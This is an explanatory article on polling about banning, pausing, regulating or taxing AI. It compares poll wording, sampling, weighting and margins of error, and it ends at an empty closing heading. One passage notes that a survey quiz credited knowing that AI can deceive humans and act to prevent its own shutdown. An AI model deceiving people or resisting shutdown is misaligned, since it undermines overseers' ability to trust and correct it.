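# Public opinion on banning or pausing AI research and on taxing AI use

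## The proposals and how polls ask about them

Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, politicians and campaigners have proposed laws to ban, pause, regulate or tax artificial intelligence (AI), and pollsters have asked the public about all of these. Most of the polling is American. Answers to the broadest question, whether AI is moving too fast, barely differ between good surveys.

In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI technology in the US is developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, 76% to 54%. Seven months earlier, 63% of 5,119 adults had said AI was developing too quickly, according to Pew Research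 Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

But when polls offer a law to stop AI development, most respondents often reject it. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, asked likely voters to choose between a ban on building more powerful AI and mandatory safety standards. In its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 66% chose the standards and 21% the ban. CBS News reported a September poll in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), under a headline stating that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

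Someone can think AI is developing too fast and still oppose banning it without contradiction. But "ban" covers several quite different laws, and the size of the majority against a ban depends on which law the pollster described, who was asked, and what the poll presented alongside it.

### What a ban would stop

A research ban is a legal prohibition on work to make AI systems more capable. Taken literally, it would stop university projects as well as company ones. A superintelligence ban is far narrower. It would prohibit only AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks, so today's chatbots would remain legal. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 is named after this idea but would go further. A pause is a temporary halt to developing more powerful AI, usually until developers meet a stated condition such as proven safety.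 While it lasts, a pause may forbid much the same work as a research ban. How long it lasts depends on who judges whether the condition has been met, which poll questions rarely specify.

Two other policies are also called bans but leave research legal. One is a ban on using AI in particular jobs, such as driving taxis. CBS News (2026) asked 2,500 adults about such uses in March, and those who would not want AI driving their taxi or handling their finances were also more likely to say the military should not use it for analysis. This pattern seems to reflect a general reluctance to hand tasks over to AI, and it is weak evidence of what people think laboratories should be allowed to build.

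The other is a halt to building data centres, the large computing sites where companies train and run AI models. A national halt would slow AI development by limiting computing power. Pollsters often ask about a smaller restriction. In the June poll, the option was to rule out new data centres in the respondent's own community. A person could choose that because of noise or electricity bills without having an opinion on AI.

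Mandatory safety standards, which stop short of a ban, would legally require developers to test and secure their most advanced models. "Slowdown" is a looser term for any policy that slows AI development without stopping it, including strict enough safety standards.

Pollsters' labels do not always fit these definitions. The full wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that the option headed "Ban", which 21% chose, was actually a pause. It would make it illegal to build more powerful systems "for the time being", until further research proved them safe. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, about 65% of American adults supported a very similar policy, an immediate pause on development until safety is proven. The gap cannot be attributed to the label alone, because the samples and dates also differ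 and only the AI Policy Institute's question included a popular alternative. The 21% figure does not show that the public rejects a permanent research ban, because the option described a temporary one.

### Three taxes, three payers

The word "tax" is similarly ambiguous. A tax on AI use rises with how much AI a person or firm uses. One version, the token tax, is charged on tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) or on their price. An automation tax, or robot tax, is charged to employers who replace workers with machines or software. An AI company tax is charged on the profits or revenue of firms that build or sell AI.

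Suppose an insurer lays off forty claims clerks and rents an AI model to do their work. Under a tax on AI use, the insurer would owe more for every claim the model reads. Under an automation tax, the amount would depend on the forty jobs it cut. The model's developer would owe an AI company tax, and the insurer would pay more only if the developer raised its prices. A student who asks a chatbot for help with an essay might pay a little under a tax on AI use but would never owe the automation tax. Most people who say they want to "tax AI" probably imagine someone else paying, and they could mean any of these three taxes.

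### Who answers

A poll of a thousand people estimates the views of more than 250 million American adults, so its accuracy depends heavily on how the pollster recruited respondents.

Some pollsters pick people at random, which is expensive. AP-NORC's respondents come from AmeriSpeak, a panel that NORC recruits by random selection. Nobody can volunteer for the panel, but most of the people selected refuse to take part. For a July 2026 poll, AP-NORC (2026) reports a panel recruitment rate of 24.9% and a survey completion rate of 29.7%, which multiply to an overall response rate of 7.4%. Fox News's pollsters draw names at random from a national list of registered voters, then reach about three quarters of them by telephone and the rest by text message (Fox News, 2026).

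The cheap way to find respondents is through an opt-in online panel, whose members signed themselves up to take surveys. The AI Policy Institute recruited its 1,007 likely voters from such panels through a marketplace called Cint Exchange. People who fill in web surveys for small rewards may be more at ease with computers than other people, which could bias a poll about AI. In its defence, the institute cites a 2023 test in which it paid the polling firm YouGov to repeat some of its questions and got closely matching results. This is somewhat reassuring, but YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so the test could not reveal a bias that it shares with the institute's panels.

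Pollsters partly correct for unrepresentative samples by weighting. If people without a degree make up half as large a share of the sample as of the population, each of them counts double. The institute weighted by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. CBS News (2026) reports weights from 0.1 to 5.0 for a May poll that YouGov ran, so one respondent could count fifty times as much as another. Weighting corrects only for the traits the pollster includes, and neither poll included how much a person uses AI.

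A poll's sponsor also matters because it usually chooses the wording. The AI Policy Institute wrote its own questionnaire and states that it contains no advocacy-push items. Most of the items seem fairly worded, but one agree-or-disagree item combines two claims, that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure somebody addresses it, and 84% agreed. A respondent who doubts the risk but sees no harm in Congress looking into it has no good way to answer.

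### Reading a margin of error

The June poll is a useful one to work through, because its published margin is wider than a reader would expect from its size. For a simple random sample, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people. Pollsters set p at 0.5, which gives the largest possible margin. With n = 1,007 the square root comes to 0.0158, and the margin to about 3.1 percentage points. If the pollster drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 would land within 3.1 points of the true figure.

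The AI Policy Institute reports a margin of error of ±4.2 points, compared with about ±3.1 for a simple random sample of the same size. The square of the ratio between the unrounded margins is about 1.85. This number, called the design effect, means that the poll's results have 1.85 times the variance of results from a simple random sample. The 1,007 interviews therefore provide about as much information as 540 random ones would.

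Most of that loss comes from weighting, which lets the quirks of a few heavily weighted respondents affect the results more. CBS News gives the design effect as 1 + CV², where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Its May weights had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so the design effect was about 1.64.

Few pollsters publish the design effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports 1.67 for a summer survey on AI. For the others, readers can work it out from the sample size and margin of error. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a February poll of likely voters, had almost the same number of respondents as the AI Policy Institute's poll and a margin of 4.7 points. Napolitan News Service's (2026) online poll of 1,000 registered voters looks more precise than either, with a margin of 3.1 points,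 but that margin comes from the simple formula, which makes no allowance for weighting.

| Poll (all 2026) | Sample | Reported margin | Simple formula | Design effect | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September, in Labow | 2,140 adults | ±2.9 | ±2.1 | 1.9 | 1,140 |
| CBS News, May | 2,064 adults | ±2.7 | ±2.2 | 1.6 | 1,320 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 1,320 adults | ±3.5 | ±2.7 | 1.67 | 790 |
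| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 likely voters | ±4.2 | ±3.1 | 1.85 | 540 |
| Future of Life Institute, February | 1,004 likely voters | ±4.7 | ±3.1 | 2.3 | 430 |
| Napolitan News Service, March | 1,000 registered voters | ±3.1 | ±3.1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |

The margin of error applies to a single percentage. The gap between two answers is less certain, because a person who leaves one side often joins the other. In the June poll, the 45-point lead (66% to 21%) has a margin of about 7 points, so it is well outside the margin. When the institute asked people to choose between a local ban on data centres and data centres with AI guardrails, the guardrails led by 47% to 38%. That 9-point lead is only slightly larger than its margin of nearly 8 points. Party breakdowns are even less precise, because the poll had only about 339 Republicans, and any single percentage for them has a margin of roughly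 7 points either way.

These calculations don't account for selection bias in who joins a panel. CBS News states that its margin excludes this bias, and the same is true of every opt-in poll in the table.

### How the question is put

A support-or-oppose question covers one policy with no alternative stated. When the AI Policy Institute asked one about a bill requiring safety tests before companies release their most powerful systems, 71% were in favour and 13% against. The format is good at showing what people would tolerate. But approving is easy because respondents give up nothing by saying yes, and someone can support five policies that could never all be law together.

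A forced choice makes people pick between stated policies. It shows which policy they prefer, but it can make one they would accept look unpopular. Someone who would be content with either a ban or safety standards has to pick one and is then counted as opposing the other. In the June poll, the ban lost badly to safety standards but won by 63% to 17% when the only other choice was no regulation. The description of each option also matters. The standards option named bioweapons and loss of human control as dangers that guardrails would have to address, while the ban option had no such list.

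A tick-all-that-apply question lists policies and lets people mark as many as they like, so the shares can add up to far more than 100%. An empty box is hard to interpret because the respondent may oppose the policy or may have stopped reading halfway down the list, so if 35% tick a policy, it doesn't follow that 65% oppose it. Academic researchers sometimes use a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policy packages whose features vary at random, to measure how much each feature affects the choice.

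The share of people a poll records as having no opinion depends partly on whether it offers "not sure" as an answer. Pew's question on the pace of AI did, and 16% chose it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which the three substantive answers add up to 99%, leaving almost nobody undecided. The "too fast" share is practically identical in the two polls, but 27% in AP-NORC's said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, compared with 19% and 2% in Pew's. The most likely explanation is that people without a view choose the middle answer when they can't choose "not sure", although the wording and dates of the polls also differ. The undecided share grows on harder questions. When Napolitan News Service asked voters whether light regulation was a bigger risk than strict rules that might let China take the lead, the result was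 43% to 33%, with 23% not sure, more than enough to overturn it.

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of the survey literature, warns that results depend heavily on question framing, sampling and timing. American opinion could therefore be read in three ways. People may want rules rather than bans, because they expect safety standards to deal with the dangers and let them keep the benefits. They may be willing to support a pause, or a ban on superintelligence, if asked about it plainly and not offered a softer option. Or most people may be undecided, and their answers may follow the wording because they have given the policies little thought.

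## The case that the public wants rules and rejects bans

On the first reading, Americans regard AI as dangerous but useful. They want the government to put binding rules on the companies that build it, but think a ban would go too far. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, told TIME in 2024 that voters don't see stopping AI as an option but think it risky to give the industry free rein, so most want "mitigated AI development with guardrails".

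Wanting rules and rejecting bans are different views that need separate evidence. If 80% of people want the government to regulate AI, many of them might also accept a ban. Pollsters have asked about regulation much more often than about prohibition, so the evidence that people want rules is considerably better than the evidence that they reject bans.

### How strong the demand for rules is

Some of the biggest majorities come from questions that are easy to say yes to. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, as Labow reports, eight in ten adults thought the government should prioritise protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 40% of the 1,002 registered voters Fox News polled in May called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another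 37% called it very urgent. Few people will tell an interviewer that human control of AI is a low priority, and calling a problem urgent commits them to nothing. An Annenberg Public Policy Center poll from early 2026 is a little more informative because 65% of Americans said the government had done too little about AI, which is a complaint about current law and not just a general wish for safety.

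Questions that mention a tradeoff are better tests of support for regulation. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports an August survey that offered two opposing options, each with its own justification. Of respondents, 59% chose strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, and 25% chose minimal regulation to promote innovation. Strict regulation led comfortably, but its support was well short of eight in ten. Using AI often doesn't seem to put people at ease, since 48% of daily users in the same survey said they were worried.

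The lead was larger in a Harris poll for the news site Axios in the spring of 2025. *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to take their time over AI and "get it right the first time", even if that delayed breakthroughs, while the other 23% wanted companies to develop it quickly, even if that led to mistakes. The 77% figure probably overstates the demand for caution, because "get it right the first time" is a flattering description of going slowly and the two shares add up to 100%, so nobody took a middle position. The question was also about how companies should behave, and a person could want companies to be careful without wanting a law that requires it.

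Sponsors with different aims have found majority support for regulation. Gallup did its 2025 research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that promotes American strength in technology. The Americans surveyed favoured US advancement in AI, but majorities also favoured government regulation and testing by independent experts.

The pattern extends beyond the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of seven countries, found strong support for regulating AI in every one. Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States, followed by Germany and Brazil, and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India. People who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulation, which is evidence against the idea that the demand for rules comes from ignorance of the technology. People who trusted technology firms were not significantly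 more or less supportive than others, so dislike of the companies doesn't explain the result either.

There is less agreement on who should be in charge. Respondents in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred governments to firms as the authority over AI, but those in the other three countries did not show as clear a preference. When the Future of Life Institute asked American adults in 2025 who should determine the development of very advanced AI, they most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth. Many people apparently want regulation but would let scientists do much of the work, and some would still give companies a say.

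### A ban on research

The best evidence against public support for a research ban comes from the Searchlight Institute, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, which surveyed 2,301 American adults in August 2025. Of those surveyed, 62% preferred AI progress with required safety testing. When asked to choose only between a research ban and no regulation, 30% chose the ban, 34% chose no regulation, and 36% were unsure.

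Few people want AI companies to operate without rules, so a ban that can't win more support than no regulation has a serious problem. If everyone in the survey answered both questions, at most 30 of the 62 points for progress with safety testing came from people who also chose the ban. At least 32 points, more than half of the support for testing, came from people who didn't choose the ban even when the alternative was no rules. These people do not seem to regard a ban as a stronger version of what they want.

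However, the 4-point lead for no regulation over a ban was practically a tie. With 2,301 people, the margin of error on that lead is about 3.3 points before allowing for weighting, and a fairly ordinary design effect of 1.5 would raise it to 4 points. The unsure group was also larger than either side, and more than twice as large as the 16% who told Pew they were unsure about the pace of AI. Some of these people may have had no opinion. Others probably had a clear opinion that neither option matched, such as a preference for safety testing.

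In a later poll, which CBS News reported in September 2026, most Americans similarly wanted AI development to slow down but not to stop. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Two majorities of the same sample must overlap, so at least some people who had this worry would still let companies keep building AI. Americans in the poll were also optimistic about scientific advances from AI, which gives them a reason to accept some danger.

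A slowdown could take many forms, though. The CBS result is good evidence that most people don't want AI development to end, but much weaker evidence about which laws they would accept to slow it.

### Bans on automating jobs

Most bans on replacing workers with machines are unpopular, even though job losses would be a likely reason for people to support a broad ban. Eight in ten want the government to prioritise protecting workers, and banning their replacement would be the most direct way to do that. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 and found that they opposed a ban on automation in most industries (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing.

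According to the magazine, the exceptions exist because these two industries already have the most exposure to AI. Voters may treat AI's dangers as theoretical until they see the effects in their own lives, and then change their minds quickly. Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, compares this with the end of Roe v. Wade, the court ruling that protected abortion rights in the US. Overturning it was unpopular beforehand, but it was hard to tell from the polls how badly the Republicans would suffer once it happened.

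If this is right, it counts against the first reading. Opposition to automation bans could be specific to 2026 and disappear industry by industry as AI reaches accountants, lawyers and lorry drivers. But the evidence covers only two industries. Manufacturing has been losing jobs to machines for decades, and voters may have wanted to protect factory workers long before ChatGPT. That wouldn't account for software engineering, where exposure to AI seems the more natural explanation. Repeating the same poll questions each year, as AI spreads through industries at different speeds, could settle the matter.

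These bans would also leave AI research legal. The Argument's result makes it less likely that the public favors bans in general, but it doesn't measure support for a ban on AI research.

### A ban on AI with feelings

There is also survey evidence on a narrow ban that would cover only AI systems with subjective experience. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. By their definition, an AI would have subjective experience if it experienced the world from its own point of view, for example by seeing, hearing or feeling pleasure or pain. The median member of the public thought there was a 5% chance that such systems already existed and a 60% chance that they would exist by 2100.

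The public leaned against a government ban on these systems, with 41% opposed and 31% in favor. But 66% agreed that governments should regulate such systems now, and 70% rejected the idea that governments should never regulate them. Although 59% thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, people mostly wanted rules rather than a prohibition.

The 10-point lead for opposition to a ban is less certain than it looks. Each person saw a random seven of the fourteen statements about policy, risks and benefits, so only about 410 members of the public would have answered the question on a ban. The margin of error on the gap between 41% and 31% in a sample of that size is about 8 points, before any allowance for weighting. The gap between support for regulation (66%) and support for a ban (31%) is far too large for sampling error to explain.

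In the same survey, the public agreed by 41% to 31% that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, even though more people opposed a government ban on building it than supported one. These positions are compatible, because a person can think an activity is wrong and still not trust the government to forbid it, or can hope that companies will show restraint without a law. Opposing a ban on some kind of AI is therefore not the same as wanting companies to build it.

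The result may also be sensitive to small changes in wording. Respondents in this survey were reluctant to support a ban, but Dreksler and colleagues point out that an earlier survey by Anthis and colleagues found majority support for bans when the questions were about "sentient AI". Philosophers often use "sentience" for the narrower capacity to have good or bad feelings, so the two surveys may have described slightly different machines. The phrase "sentient AI" might also remind ordinary respondents more of film villains.

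AI researchers were much more opposed to a ban than the public was. Two thirds of them disagreed with one, and they split almost evenly on immediate regulation, 41% to 40%. The public is fairly restrictive compared with these researchers, who know the technology best, and looks moderate only compared with people who want to stop AI altogether.

### Rules that survive an argument

Most polls ask for an opinion on the spot, but the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland first briefs respondents on each proposal and shows them arguments for and against it, then asks what they would decide. Experts from each side review the material beforehand to check that the briefing is accurate and that the arguments are the strongest available. If support for AI regulation came only from people who hadn't thought of the objections, it should shrink in a survey like this.

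The programme has done this twice. Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a February 2024 survey of 3,610 registered voters. Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 1,202 adults conducted between 30 July and 7 August 2025, shortly after the White House released a plan that opposed AI regulation. Both samples came from opt-in panels.

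| Proposal | In favour, 2024 (registered voters) | In favour, 2025 (adults) |
|---|---|---|
| Government test before AI that makes life-changing decisions goes into use | 81% | 79% |
| Government audits of such AI already in use | 77% | 78% |
| Disclosure to the government, on request, of how companies trained it | 72% | 74% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% |
| Labels on all publicly shared deepfakes | 83% | 80% |
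| Ban on distributing pornographic deepfakes without consent | 86% | – |
| New federal agency for AI | 74% | – |
| International agency to inspect large-scale AI projects | 77% | – |
| Treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% |

Most people want decision-making AI regulated, even though a large part of the public accepts that regulation has real drawbacks. In 2025, between 59% and 69% found each argument against regulation convincing, including the argument that so much caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found each argument in favour convincing. At least 46% of the sample must therefore have been convinced by both the most persuasive objection (69%) and the least persuasive argument in favour (77%).

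Support for testing before use also held up across parties. Between 2024 and 2025 it went from 76% to 84% among Republicans and from 88% to 81% among Democrats. The Republican rise is uncertain because the first sample was of registered voters and the second was of all adults. But there is no sign that Republicans followed their president, whose White House had come out against regulation between the two polls.

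The Maryland surveys are limited evidence for the first reading. Their questions on testing, audits and disclosure are about AI that helps to decide who gets a loan, a job or a hospital bed, and the briefing material compared the proposed rules to US drug regulation. Mandatory safety standards for the most advanced models are a different subject. Someone could support rules for decision-making AI because of racial bias in hiring software without ever having thought about losing control of AI. The closest proposal to such standards was an international agency with authority to monitor and inspect large-scale AI projects, which 77% favoured in 2024. The surveys also never offered a research ban, so they can show that rules are popular after people hear serious arguments, but not that a ban would be unpopular under the same conditions.

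### Help for workers

The popular alternative to banning AI over job losses is to help the people affected. In a poll by Harris and the Milken Institute, an economic think tank, 80% of Americans wanted the government to start preparing programmes now to help workers through the transition to AI. Workers supported insurance against lower wages, free training at community colleges and advance notice of layoffs, according to *80% of Americans want AI workforce programs now* (Kornbluh and Rodney, 2026). Kornbluh is a former White House technology official and Rodney is Harris's chief strategy officer.

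They conclude that workers do not want to stop the technology, citing the 69% who believe AI can create more opportunity than it eliminates. This doesn't quite follow, because plenty of people believe that AI *can* do this but doubt that it will, or doubt that the opportunities will come to them. Only 27% of workers in the same poll expected to be better off in five years, compared with 68% of business leaders. The question about government programmes also didn't offer a ban as an alternative, and a worker who would like to ban AI still has good reason to want free training in case the ban never comes.

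The poll does fit well with The Argument's results. The voters the magazine surveyed opposed most automation bans, but said they would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) if AI caused the widespread problems people fear. Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor, warned against making too much of this, because people haven't worked through what such a policy would involve. A basic income of $15,000 a year is very different from one of $50,000. Still, these voters seemed more willing to pay for the consequences of automation than to ban it in most industries.

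### Prohibitions that people like

The Maryland surveys show that the public supports some bans, which is enough to refute the general claim that it rejects them. Large majorities favoured banning deepfakes from campaign advertisements. In 2025, 74% favoured a treaty to ban the development of lethal autonomous weapons, which can fire on targets without human control, with an international agency to enforce it. Majorities had also found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the warning that enemies might gain an upper hand by using such weapons. In the 2024 poll that Colson was discussing with TIME, 63% of voters thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14% disagreed.

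The weapons treaty is particularly relevant because it would ban developing a kind of AI, not just using it. People evidently don't object in principle to a law that restricts what engineers may build. They also don't seem to think other countries would make such a ban pointless by ignoring it, or at least that worry didn't stop three quarters of them from supporting one.

The simplest explanation for why people would ban killer robots but not AI research is that a research ban would take away something they want, while a ban on a specific harmful product mostly wouldn't. Almost nobody expects to benefit from an autonomous weapon or a faked campaign video, but 57% of Americans surveyed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in early 2026 expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research. If this explanation is right, support for a ban depends more on how much useful AI it would take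 away than on the word "ban".

The survey on subjective experience doesn't fit this perfectly, since that ban was also narrow, and only 31% supported it. But the harm was less obvious than with a weapon, and many people thought machines would need subjective experience to do some useful jobs. A majority of the public believed, for example, that an AI would need it to work as a therapist. They may have thought the ban would rule out some helpful machines.

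Most Americans want binding rules on AI, and many are willing to ban particular products they see as harmful. In polls that ask directly, only a minority wants to end AI research or stop development altogether. These findings support a narrower claim than that the public wants rules and rejects bans.

### Whether a pause counts as a ban

Even this narrower version leaves out a temporary pause, the policy that many campaigners propose. Someone who rejects a permanent research ban might still accept a temporary one. "Slow but not stop" doesn't clarify this, because a two-year pause could count as stopping development for those two years or as slowing it over twenty.

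The distinction between a ban and a temporary halt seems to matter a great deal. In the Searchlight survey, 30% chose a research ban over no regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 63% chose a halt "for the time being" over the same alternative. Some of the difference may be due to the different samples, the large unsure group in Searchlight's survey, and the ten months between the polls. Anger about AI has been growing. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Americans who said they were angry about it rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. But a promise that the halt would end probably makes some difference to people who want AI's benefits.

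People may not see rules and a pause as competing policies. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, nearly three quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. If the whole sample answered both questions, more than a third must have supported both policies, including more than half of those who supported a pause. Strictly speaking, development can't continue slowly and stop immediately. These respondents may have been confused, but they may also have meant that they would accept any policy that makes AI companies more careful.

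The popular rules also resemble a pause more than their supporters may notice. Under the testing rule that 79% favoured in the Maryland survey, an AI program that fails its test stays illegal until the developer fixes it. A pause until AI is proven safe is also a prohibition that lifts once a condition is met, but it applies before a company builds the system rather than before it puts the system to use, and the proof could take far longer to produce. Someone who accepts the testing rule has already agreed that an AI company may have to wait for permission, so the remaining dispute is over how early the wait should start and how long it might last.

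## The case that the public would back a pause or a ban on superintelligence

Advocates argue that pollsters who found little support for a ban didn't ask about the more limited laws many campaigners want. These laws would be limited either in time, as in a pause, or in scope, as in a ban on superintelligence. Advocates claim that most Americans, including most Republicans, support a law with either limit.

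Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science (making AI do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that "the risk from present models is low". But he and other researchers believe that AI could kill all humans if it keeps developing, and they put the chance of this within a decade above 10%, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. If they are right, a law could allow present models and stop only more powerful ones.

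Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, makes the political version of this argument in a press release from the institute. He accepts that many people want powerful AI tools for science and medicine, but he calls the race to build smarter-than-human AI that replaces people "wildly out of step with what the public wants."

### A halt with a condition attached

Aguirre's evidence was a survey of 2,000 American adults that the communications firm Bryson Gillette conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on the development of advanced AI until developers prove it safe.

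The full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), lists the item as "Immediate pause until safety is proven". Respondents rated it and several other approaches on a scale from strongly support to strongly oppose, with a neutral midpoint. They had read descriptions of expert-level AI, which would match skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks, and superhuman AI, which would far exceed the best human performance at almost all mental work.

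Respondents also rated arguments on both sides. Eighty-three percent thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 60 percent thought the same of competing with other countries. So they had at least seen the downsides a pause might have. The descriptions were slightly alarming in places, though. In one, respondents read that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take "months or even weeks".

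A bigger problem is that people could support as many approaches as they liked, and some seem to have supported nearly everything. The list included both the pause and "unrestricted development", and if someone supported both, their support for the pause is weak evidence of what they want. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both of those. Unrestricted development also had the support of 39% of daily AI users and 39% of the people who knew least about what AI can do.

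Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a very similar result from a question the polling company funded itself. Between 30 July and 4 August 2025, Verasight told 1,509 American adults that some experts wanted to halt work on AI "that can outperform humans at most tasks" temporarily, "until stronger regulations are in place". About 67% supported the idea, 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure. Slightly more than half of the supporters were strongly in favour, while only 5% of the whole sample was strongly opposed.

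Verasight's sample is also better than most. The company recruited part of its panel by drawing addresses and phone numbers at random, and its 3.1-point margin of error includes some allowance for weighting. The formula for a simple random sample would give 2.5 points, so the design effect is about 1.5 and the poll is about as precise as a random sample of roughly 1,000 people.

The Future of Life Institute's pause would last until developers proved that advanced AI is safe, which might take decades or be impossible, while Congress could end Verasight's pause by passing a law. Somebody who only wants safety rules could support Verasight's pause to force Congress to write them, so the 67% supports the first reading almost as well as the second.

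Support for the two versions still differed by only 3 points, which is within the margin of error. Most people probably respond to the general idea of a temporary halt for safety and think much less about what would end it. If so, these polls are reasonable evidence that the idea is popular, but little evidence of how long a halt people would tolerate.

### A permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI

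Many Americans supported banning advanced AI technologies before ChatGPT existed. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports three surveys of American adults, each with between 1,099 and 1,232 respondents. The researchers ran the first in late 2021, repeated it in April and May 2023, and ran a supplement with mostly different questions between May and July 2023. In 2021, 57.7% supported a ban on developing sentience in AI, meaning the capacity for good and bad experiences. The researchers had asked forecasters to predict this figure, and the median forecast was 24.4%.

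By 2023 there were majorities for all five of the bans that the researchers asked about.

| Ban on | Support, April–May 2023 | Support, May–July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot-human hybrids | 67.8% | 72.3% |
| AI-enhanced humans | 65.8% | 71.1% |
| Development of sentience in AI | 61.5% | 69.5% |
| Data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI | – | 64.4% |
| Artificial general intelligence smarter than humans | – | 62.9% |

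The trend on sentient AI is weaker than it may look. Support rose from 57.7% to 61.5% between the two surveys that asked the same questions, which is the fair comparison. Testing many questions at once makes some changes look significant by chance, and after Anthis and colleagues corrected for this, the rise narrowly missed their cutoff. The jump to 69.5% a few weeks later was twice as large as the change over the previous year and a half. That is too big to be sampling error, but public opinion is unlikely to have moved so fast. The supplement had more questions about AI's risks to humans, which may have made people more cautious.

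The table also casts doubt on whether the public carefully picks out the most dangerous systems. Hubinger worries about smarter-than-human AI, but banning it was the least popular of the five proposals in the supplement. More people supported banning AI-enhanced humans, which few people expect to cause extinction. Some of the support for these bans probably comes from a dislike of strange technology that blurs the line between people and machines.

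In the 2024 survey described in the last section, only 31% of the public supported a ban on AI with subjective experience. Part of the gap may come from the answer scale. For agree-or-disagree questions, Anthis and colleagues generally used a scale with no neutral point, so anyone with a slight leaning had to pick a side or tick "no opinion". In the 2024 survey, 28% took neither side. Support would have reached 59% only if all of them had leaned towards the ban, so the scale probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

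Other surveys on smarter-than-human AI found similar majorities. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports an early YouGov poll of 1,118 voters for the AI Policy Institute, in which 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent such AI. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 64% chose one of the two most restrictive answers to a question about how companies should develop superhuman AI, if at all. About 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, and about 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. This 64% is separate from the 64% who supported a pause.

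This question is better evidence than the pause item because respondents had to choose one answer, and the choices included developing superhuman AI through normal business processes. The results also support the idea that people are more willing to ban AI when the ban is narrow, since 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and only 17% thought the same of expert-level AI. Still, 30% is well short of a majority for permanently banning superintelligence. When asked what they expected to happen, 67% thought somebody would develop superhuman AI and 23% thought something would prevent it.

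People who scored well on a quiz about what AI can already do were the most cautious, with 72% choosing one of the two restrictive answers on superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. Advocates could use this to argue that support for a ban comes from understanding the technology. But the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive humans and can act to prevent its own shutdown. Believing either is a reason to be cautious, so the scores partly reflect worry about AI.

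Bryson Gillette also ran the most recent survey, of 1,000 registered voters, at the end of September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The survey defined superintelligent AI as AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", with science, strategy and persuasion as examples.

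The 58% doesn't establish that a majority wants a ban, because people can oppose what companies do without wanting a law against it. In the survey on subjective experience, support for a government ban was 10 points lower than agreement that developers should never build such AI. A similar drop here would leave support for a superintelligence ban at about 48%. This is a rough guess, since people may fear superintelligence more than a machine with feelings.

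Support for stopping smarter-than-human AI seems to have stayed at around 60% since 2023, even though AI improved enormously in that time. The surveys word their questions too differently to rule out a moderate rise or fall in support, but there is no sign of a surge.

### A bill that combines the two

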